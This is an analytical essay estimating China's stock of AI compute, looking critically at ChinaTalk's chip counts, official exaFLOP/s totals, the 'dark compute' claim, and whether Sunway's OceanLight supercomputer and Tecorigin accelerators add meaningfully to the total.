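In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated China's stock of AI compute from its workloads. He calculated that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. The largest item, at 50,000, is businesses that connect their own software to AI models. Corvino extrapolated American demand from an OpenAI report and assumed that Chinese demand was 40 percent as large. Casual users add little to the total because 300 million people asking a few short questions a day need only about 1,000 H100s. He is least sure of the 45,000 he allowed for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

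To estimate training compute, Corvino started with the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and added 50 percent, because he suspects that Chinese developers understate their compute. He then estimated training budgets for 20 companies and state bodies and added image, video and self-driving models. The total was about 298 million H100-hours a year, which 128,000 H100s could supply by running for four months of the year at 80 percent utilization.

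To allow for idle chips, Corvino then assumed that inference chips are busy 55 percent of the time, so 237,000 busy chips imply 431,000 installed ones. Adding the training pool brings the total to about 558,000, the smallest stock that could handle the work. He also assumed that only 20 percent of all the AI chips China has ever bought are in use at any given moment, the rest being in transit, under installation, in reserve or idle. Dividing 558,000 by 20 percent gives 2.8 million chips bought. At 10 percent the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

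This last division counts idle time twice, because the 558,000 chips already include those waiting between requests or training runs. If 20 percent of all chips are active, the calculation should start from the 237,000 active for inference and the average of 34,000 active for training over the year. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives a stock of about 1.4 million chips, half of Corvino's figure.

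The 20 percent figure comes from conversations and commonly proposed ranges. Official data do not help much. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives a rack utilization rate of 71.4 percent for China's computing facilities in mid-2026, but a rack in use can still hold idle chips.

Corvino and Zakaria both arrived at 2.8 million, and did not compare numbers until both had finished. The match deserves little weight, although they took it as a sign that they might be roughly right. Corvino's own assumptions allow anything from 1.9 to 5.6 million. The totals also cover different things, since Corvino counts chips that China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is chips that Chinese companies rent. Corvino's minimum of 558,000 is more useful because it does not depend on the 20 percent figure.

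### What Chinese officials report

Chinese officials regularly announce the country's "intelligent computing power", their term for computing capacity suited to AI. Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, gave a total of 788 exaFLOP/s at a conference in August 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). The total for the end of 2025 comes from an annual report by the National Data Administration, a separate agency, which the Xinhua reporter 高 (2026) summarized in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the ministry's total for March 2026. CCTV News reported the ministry's June total, and 周 and 赵 (2026) reported the latest, for September, in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*.

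| End of | Agency | ExaFLOP/s | Equivalent in H100s at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The last column shows each total divided by the H100's 16-bit speed. The December 2025 figure, 1.6 million, is close to the 1.8 million chips inside China in Zakaria's count. This agreement is better evidence than the match between the two ChinaTalk estimates, because the officials presumably did not use Epoch AI's sales data.

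The comparison depends on what the officials counted. The National Data Administration labels its total as 16-bit. The ministry's statements don't specify a precision, though *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) labels the 788 figure as 16-bit. Nvidia advertises two 16-bit speeds, and the higher one, which is double the other, is for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros. If Chinese officials added up advertised rates of that kind, 1,590 exaFLOP/s would equal only about 800,000 H100s.

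Official counting methods have changed before. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put China's total computing power at 280 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2024, measured at 32 bits. Intelligent computing accounted for 90 exaFLOP/s of that, according to the Fujian government (2025). The mid-2025 figure of 788 exaFLOP/s is almost nine times as high, probably mostly because the measurement switched to 16 bits. An A100 or H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

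The two agencies also seem to count differently. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the head of the National Institute of Data Development put the total at 2,400 exaFLOP/s for June 2026, about 10 percent more than the ministry's figure. That is 50.9 percent above the total at the end of 2025, which fits the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590. Part of the apparent doubling in the second half of 2025 may therefore come from the table switching agencies.

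Officials can directly observe only part of the computing power they report. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) reported that a national monitoring system covered 857 exaFLOP/s in December 2025. That is 54 percent of the year-end total. An earlier national total, in the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) from CAICT, a state think tank, was also calculated. The paper estimated general-purpose computing from servers and left out personal computers and phones.

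### The "6,000 times" claim

The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (April 2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post article, compared the official figure of 1,882 exaFLOP/s with China's computing power on the TOP500 list. It cited experts who said China might have a "dark pool" of compute thousands of times larger than its public reports suggest.

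The ratio implies that China's TOP500 entries add up to about 0.3 exaFLOP/s. Those entries are measured speeds in 64-bit arithmetic, while the national total is apparently a theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The article acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable and estimates that the national total would fall to between 120 and 230 exaFLOP/s by the TOP500 standard.

That still leaves a gap of roughly 400 to 750 times, mostly because the national total includes the data centers of cloud and internet companies, which have little reason to enter the TOP500. The United States has a similar gap even though its government laboratories still submit their flagship machines. If the United States has 72 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's national shares suggest, its total is about 14,000 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, while El Capitan, its fastest listed machine,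 scored 1.8 exaFLOP/s.

LineShine joined the list in June 2026 and added 2.2 exaFLOP/s to China's entries. The same division then gave a ratio below 1,000, even though China's AI compute had grown. The ratio mainly measures how much China submits to the TOP500, so it cannot show how many undisclosed supercomputers the country has.

### What forecasters assume

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, projects that China will hold about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. It attributes that share to smuggled chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* complained that the scenario's compute forecast almost ignores Chinese chip production. Another commenter, who referred to the forecasters as "we", replied that American companies were investing four to five times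 as much as Chinese ones and that Huawei's system was about half as cost-efficient. Together, those figures would mean China was adding compute at about a ninth of the American rate.

Later estimates of China's share have been fairly close to 12 percent. By October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. Zakaria's total, which includes rented chips, is 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. King's projection is much lower relative to the United States: China would own less than 5 percent as much compute in 2026, while Epoch AI's shares imply 14 percent as much. King's figure would make more sense if it covered only chips acquired that year.

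Forecasts of the official total have been less accurate. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 and 2,782 in 2028. The official total for 2025 was 53 percent higher than IDC expected, and by September 2026 China had almost reached the 2028 forecast. Some of the difference may come from how officials count.

China's future share depends heavily on imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that the H100 uses. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes a scenario in which the United States exports three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in a year. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so this would more than double the stock inside China at the end of 2025. The United States now permits some H200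 sales but reportedly limits each customer to 75,000 chips.

The Chinese government aims to reach 9,800 exaFLOP/s by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Reaching that target from the September 2026 total requires growth of about 37 percent a year, compared with the 146 percent that the ministry reported for the previous 12 months.

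### From national stock to a single training run

A country's total compute is a poor guide to the largest model it can train, because a training run needs chips that are free at the same time and either in one place or closely linked. If all 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China could work together at 35 percent utilization, they would match the training compute of Grok 4 in about nine days. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, would take about seven months. Colossus 2, the largest American AI data center, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger and could do it in two weeks.

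Chinese officials counted 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips each at the end of 2025 and 52 by mid-2026. Ten thousand of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips equal about 7,700 H100s. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025) considers clusters this size necessary for training large general models from scratch. Smaller centers can train small models, adapt existing ones or serve users. The same report found that use varies widely between centers and that those built by local governments or state companies have room to improve. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告(2026年)* (2026) notes that pooling centers is difficult, partly because they contain different kinds of chips and the networks between them are slow. The national platform could assign only 110 exaFLOP/s to users, about 7 percent of the official total, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

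China's compute is also divided among many owners. Corvino's training pool of 128,000 H100-equivalents is spread over some 20 organizations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is nearly as much as Zakaria found in all of China, although OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training.

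Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks China already has enough compute to build frontier AI. In an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he argued that developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because AI computations can run in parallel. The connections between the chips limit how well this works. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the bandwidth of Huawei's newer chip-to-chip network at less than half that of Nvidia's, and adds that the main AI software frameworks support it less well. Huang's argument has some support from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as discussed in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If those chips were as fast as the Ascend 910C, the cluster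 equaled about 38,000 H100s, or 2 percent of the compute stock inside China.

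## How much do Sunway systems count in those estimates?

OceanLight accounts for 0.6 percent of the 16-bit computing power in the main public dataset of AI supercomputers, and ChinaTalk's chip count leaves it out. In 2021, when it was new, it was equal to about a third of the Chinese capacity in that dataset. China has since added so much other hardware that it would take dozens of unseen systems the size of OceanLight to raise the national total by a tenth. A company in Wuxi that sells AI accelerators may matter more, although its connection to the Sunway design is unconfirmed.

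### Counting machines one by one

Most chip counts start from sales, so they miss processors that nobody sells. Pilz and colleagues looked for individual machines instead. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on a single campus that could support the training of large AI models. It must contain suitable chips and, when it starts operating, have at least 1 percent of the peak speed of the leading AI supercomputer at that time.

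The team ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. The searches found more than 20,000 websites, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out about 2,500 possible systems from them. The team added TOP500 entries and the machines used for known AI models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. The team analyzed 470 of its 825 entries, leaving out planned systems, likely duplicates and other doubtful cases.

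Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is uneven. ByteDance reportedly had 310,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and Tencent had 230,000, but Pilz and colleagues found only about 8,000 of ByteDance's and none of Tencent's. Government machines are easier to find because governments publish more about them.

This uneven coverage exaggerates Sunway's share, because the dataset includes all of OceanLight but is missing most commercial clusters. If the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, OceanLight's real share in March 2025 was between 0.06 and 0.12 percent. Pilz and colleagues warn that their breakdown by chip type is probably unrepresentative.

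Outsiders cannot fully check the Chinese entries. The paper withholds the method for finding them because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had lost their content or started serving malware. In the continuing version of the dataset, Epoch AI also hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit, according to its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025). This is meant to protect sources and give owners less reason to remove information. Rounding can change a value by as much as a third, as when 1.49 exaFLOP/s becomes 1 exaFLOP/s. Some trusted researchers may get the full data on request.

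OceanLight is an exception, because the paper discusses it by name and says it has 108,544 Sunway chips. That equals 106 cabinets of 1,024 nodes, about 1 percent more than the counts in Lockwood's *New Sunway*. Lockwood is less sure of the machine's location, listing it as "(maybe) Qingdao".

### Is the SW26010-Pro an AI chip?

Pilz and colleagues accept any chip already in an earlier dataset of machine-learning hardware. They check other chips against four criteria: support for a precision common in AI training, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, and a record of training a notable AI model. Only the first is clearly true of the SW26010-Pro.

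The Sunway chip's arithmetic circuits seem to be general-purpose. *TensorMD* (2023), a paper on a molecular simulation program, describes the same 390-core layout under the name SW39000, with cores that handle 512 bits at a time. Each core can therefore process 32 16-bit numbers at once, or 64 operations per clock cycle when it does a multiply-and-add on each number. At 2.25 GHz, 384 such cores do 55.296 teraFLOP/s, exactly the chip's published 16-bit peak. The general-purpose circuits therefore account for all of that speed, and the chip probably has no separate matrix hardware. The H100 has such hardware, which is why it runs about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, compared with four times for the Sunway chip.

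The chip also lacks high-bandwidth memory. This is a weak reason to exclude it, because it has more memory bandwidth relative to its 16-bit speed than the H100 does.

Sunway's role in training AI models is harder to judge. Pilz and colleagues tabulate the hardware behind 445 notable models. Nvidia chips trained 144, Google's 72, Huawei's two and AMD's one. No Sunway chip appears, but the hardware is unknown for the other 226, about half of the total. BaGuaLu is the obvious candidate for a Sunway-trained model, though its developers published a training speed but no finished model.

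A strict reading of the four features would exclude OceanLight. Pilz and colleagues say in a footnote that they were unsure about it, because few details were available and its processors "primarily serve as CPUs". They included it because the chips support 16-bit operations and the system was among the ten fastest AI supercomputers of its time. They could have left it out, as they did 14 other systems for reasons such as unsuitable chips.

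Including OceanLight seems right for a dataset of theoretical capacity. BaGuaLu showed that the machine can run large-model training, however inefficiently, and many of the GPU systems in the dataset have no published training speed. Including it affects the dataset's chip count much more than its computing power. OceanLight was the first system in the dataset with more than 100,000 chips, nearly four times as many as Summit, the leader in 2019, had. Sunway supplied about 5 percent of the chips whose maker is known, but only 0.6 percent of the 16-bit performance.

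The dataset includes 160,000 units of another Chinese supercomputer processor, the MT-3000, but they account for 0.0 percent of the total performance, most likely because the team had no 16-bit speed for the chip. If it were as fast as the Sunway chip, those units would add 8.8 exaFLOP/s, more than OceanLight does.

### A shrinking share

The 108,544 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 6.0 exaFLOP/s. The table compares this with the Chinese systems Pilz and colleagues found and with the IDC national totals they used to check their coverage.

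| End of | Chinese systems in the dataset (exaFLOP/s) | OceanLight as a share | IDC's total for China (exaFLOP/s) | OceanLight as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18.8 | 32% | 155 | 3.9% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 17% | 260 | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 14% | 417 | 1.4% |
| 2024 | 146 | 4.1% | 725 | 0.8% |

IDC may not count government machines built from custom chips, so the last column compares sizes and may not show a true share. It is still the better guide to how fast OceanLight lost importance. OceanLight's share of the dataset fell from 14 to 4.1 percent in 2024 partly because coverage improved that year. The dataset's Chinese total grew three-and-a-half-fold, while IDC's total rose by 74 percent. OceanLight equals 0.2 percent of the industry ministry's total for September 2026.

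The early figures affect the paper's finding that China's share of global AI supercomputer performance in the dataset rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 percent by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the peak was real or came from their low coverage. They found fewer new Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022, so each large one had more influence on the total.

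By a rough calculation, a debatable decision about one processor could change China's share of the dataset by about nine percentage points. If China's 18.8 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2021 was 40 percent of the dataset, the world total was 47 exaFLOP/s. Without OceanLight's 6 exaFLOP/s, China would have had 12.8 out of 41, or 31 percent. This assumes that the dataset counts OceanLight from 2021, which is likely because the machine was reportedly tested in March of that year. OceanLight cannot explain the whole peak, because China's share would have risen by half since 2019 even without it.

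By 2025 the same decision hardly mattered. Colossus had raised the threshold for inclusion to 2,000 H100-equivalents, measured at the H100's 8-bit speed. OceanLight has about 3,000 by that measure, so a new machine of its size would only just have qualified.

### Missing from the chip count

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents names ten Chinese suppliers: Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon, Hygon, Enflame, Moore Threads, Iluvatar, Biren and MetaX. Sunway's chip designers are not among them. Their absence makes sense in a count based mostly on company reports and shipments, because the SW26010-Pro went into a government machine and has no known commercial sales.

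Adding OceanLight to ChinaTalk's count would raise the estimate by about 0.1 percent, or 0.2 percent at 16-bit precision, though the count includes suppliers of similar size. OceanLight is equivalent to 3,000 H100s, compared with about 2,300 for Biren's 12,000 chips and 3,750 for Moore Threads. ChinaTalk also leaves out Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, because no one has published their specifications.

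TaihuLight would change the estimates even less. Even if its chips ran four times as fast at 16-bit precision as at 64-bit, as OceanLight's do, the system would equal only about 500 H100s.

### What if there are many more?

The best reason to doubt these small percentages is that they cover only the machines outsiders know about. China stopped submitting its flagship systems to the TOP500, and if it kept one exascale machine off the list, it could have kept others off too. Sunway machines would also be easier to build in quantity than Huawei's. They use an older manufacturing process and ordinary server memory, while a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output.

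ChinaTalk counts chips when they are sold or smuggled, so in principle its total already includes the chips in a hidden cluster if they come from Huawei or Nvidia. The total could still leave out machines built from processors that ChinaTalk does not count, such as Sunway's.

The stock inside China was about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Increasing it by 10 percent would take another 180,000, or 60 OceanLights at 3,000 each. Those machines would need about 6.5 million processors, five times the 1.25 million Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count of Huawei's supply. At 16-bit precision, each OceanLight counts for twice as much, so 30 machines with 3.2 million processors would be enough. Comparing sustained training speed instead of peak speed would nearly double the number of machines, because BaGuaLu reached 19 percent of peak and Zhai's later GPU system reached 35 percent.

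Power would be a serious obstacle too. The Wuxi center has not disclosed OceanLight's consumption. Frontier, which has a similar 64-bit speed and newer chips, uses 21 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores*. Sixty machines would draw about 1.3 gigawatts at that level, or 2.1 gigawatts at a less optimistic 35 megawatts each. Colossus needed about 0.3 gigawatts for slightly more AI compute in March 2025. A government that wanted secret AI capacity would have little reason to choose OceanLights if it could get almost any other accelerator.

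Keeping so many machines secret would also be hard. The Next Platform published OceanLight's reported Linpack result the year it was tested, and scientists who used the machine were publishing papers by the end of that year. This evidence is limited, because a machine that was successfully kept secret would leave no such record. A few unknown machines, perhaps for weapons work, are quite possible. Five more OceanLights would add less than 1 percent to the national stock, or under 2 percent at 16-bit precision.

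LineShine is a useful test because it was little documented before it was officially measured. Before its Linpack result, Tom's Hardware put it at 40,960 processors. The core count in the TOP500 entry implies 45,360, so the earlier figure was about 10 percent too low. At 16-bit precision, the fastest machine on the public list equals about 11,000 H100s, or 0.6 percent of the stock inside China.

Companies now exhibit larger AI systems publicly. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls China's first domestically produced AI cluster with 100,000 accelerator cards. The chips in ChinaTalk's list range from 0.13 H100-equivalents each for Baidu's to 0.77 for Huawei's Ascend 910C. If the Dawning 8000's cards fall within that range, a full cluster has as many H100-equivalents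 as 4 to 26 OceanLights.

### Signs of a newer Sunway machine

The only specific report of a newer Sunway supercomputer is weak. Tom's Hardware described a "new" machine in Wuxi with about 19.2 million cores in 49,230 nodes, and concluded that it had more processors than before. But OceanLight has more than twice as many nodes, and the processor appears to be the same 390-core design. Most likely, a research team used 46 percent of OceanLight and Tom's Hardware mistook this for a complete new system. If the machine is separate, it adds 2.7 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, less than half of OceanLight's performance.

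Later work still ran on OceanLight. Tom's Hardware's *China's supercomputer breakthrough uses 37 million processor cores* describes a quantum chemistry calculation on "an existing Oceanlite supercomputer", and the 2025 rocket-fuel flame simulation used 98,304 OceanLight nodes. Scientists competing for speed records would presumably have moved to a larger Sunway system if they could use one. These cases cannot rule out a successor reserved for military work.

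In *环球产业对话之863计划*, Lin (2026) refers to the Wuxi center's "new-generation" Sunway system. This probably means OceanLight too, because researchers have used that phrase for it since at least 2023.

### AI accelerators from Wuxi

The Sunway design may have a commercial descendant. Tecorigin, a company founded in Wuxi in 2019, sells AI accelerator cards, servers and liquid-cooled systems, according to Preqin's *Tecorigin*. Tecorigin's chief product officer told Lin that the company follows a "heterogeneous many-core" approach, a term researchers also use for Sunway processors. Tecorigin servers run at the Wuxi center's computing site in Yan'an and at a supercomputing center in Yancheng.

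These connections make a common origin plausible but do not prove it. Lin presents the Wuxi center and Tecorigin as parts of one chain from research to production but does not say that Tecorigin's chip derives from a Sunway processor. Preqin's profile does not mention Sunway. "Heterogeneous many-core" is also a broad term that could describe chips with little else in common.

Whatever their origin, Tecorigin's cards are better suited to ordinary AI development than OceanLight is. DeepSpeed, a widely used open-source program for training large models, added support for Tecorigin's hardware using code from a Tecorigin engineer (DeepSpeed, *Tecorigin sdaa accelerator*). The company claims 80 "P" of computing power per cabinet. If this means petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, a cabinet equals about 81 H100s, compared with 57 for an OceanLight cabinet of 1,024 nodes.

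Tecorigin's total output is unknown, but Lin describes some of the plans. Hanteng, a server manufacturer in the nearby city of Xinghua, has long-term supply agreements with Tecorigin and the processor company Loongson. Hanteng's factory is to provide the core hardware for five clusters of 10,000 cards each, under contracts signed in December 2025. The first clusters were due to open in March 2026.

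If Tecorigin supplied all 50,000 cards, and they were as fast as the other Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's list, the clusters would equal 6,500 to 38,000 H100s. That is 2 to 13 times OceanLight's compute, and 0.4 to 2 percent of the stock inside China at the end of 2025. Hanteng hopes to make 100,000 servers a year, each with room for up to eight Tecorigin cards. When Lin visited, the factory was still in trial production, making 500 to 1,000 servers a month.
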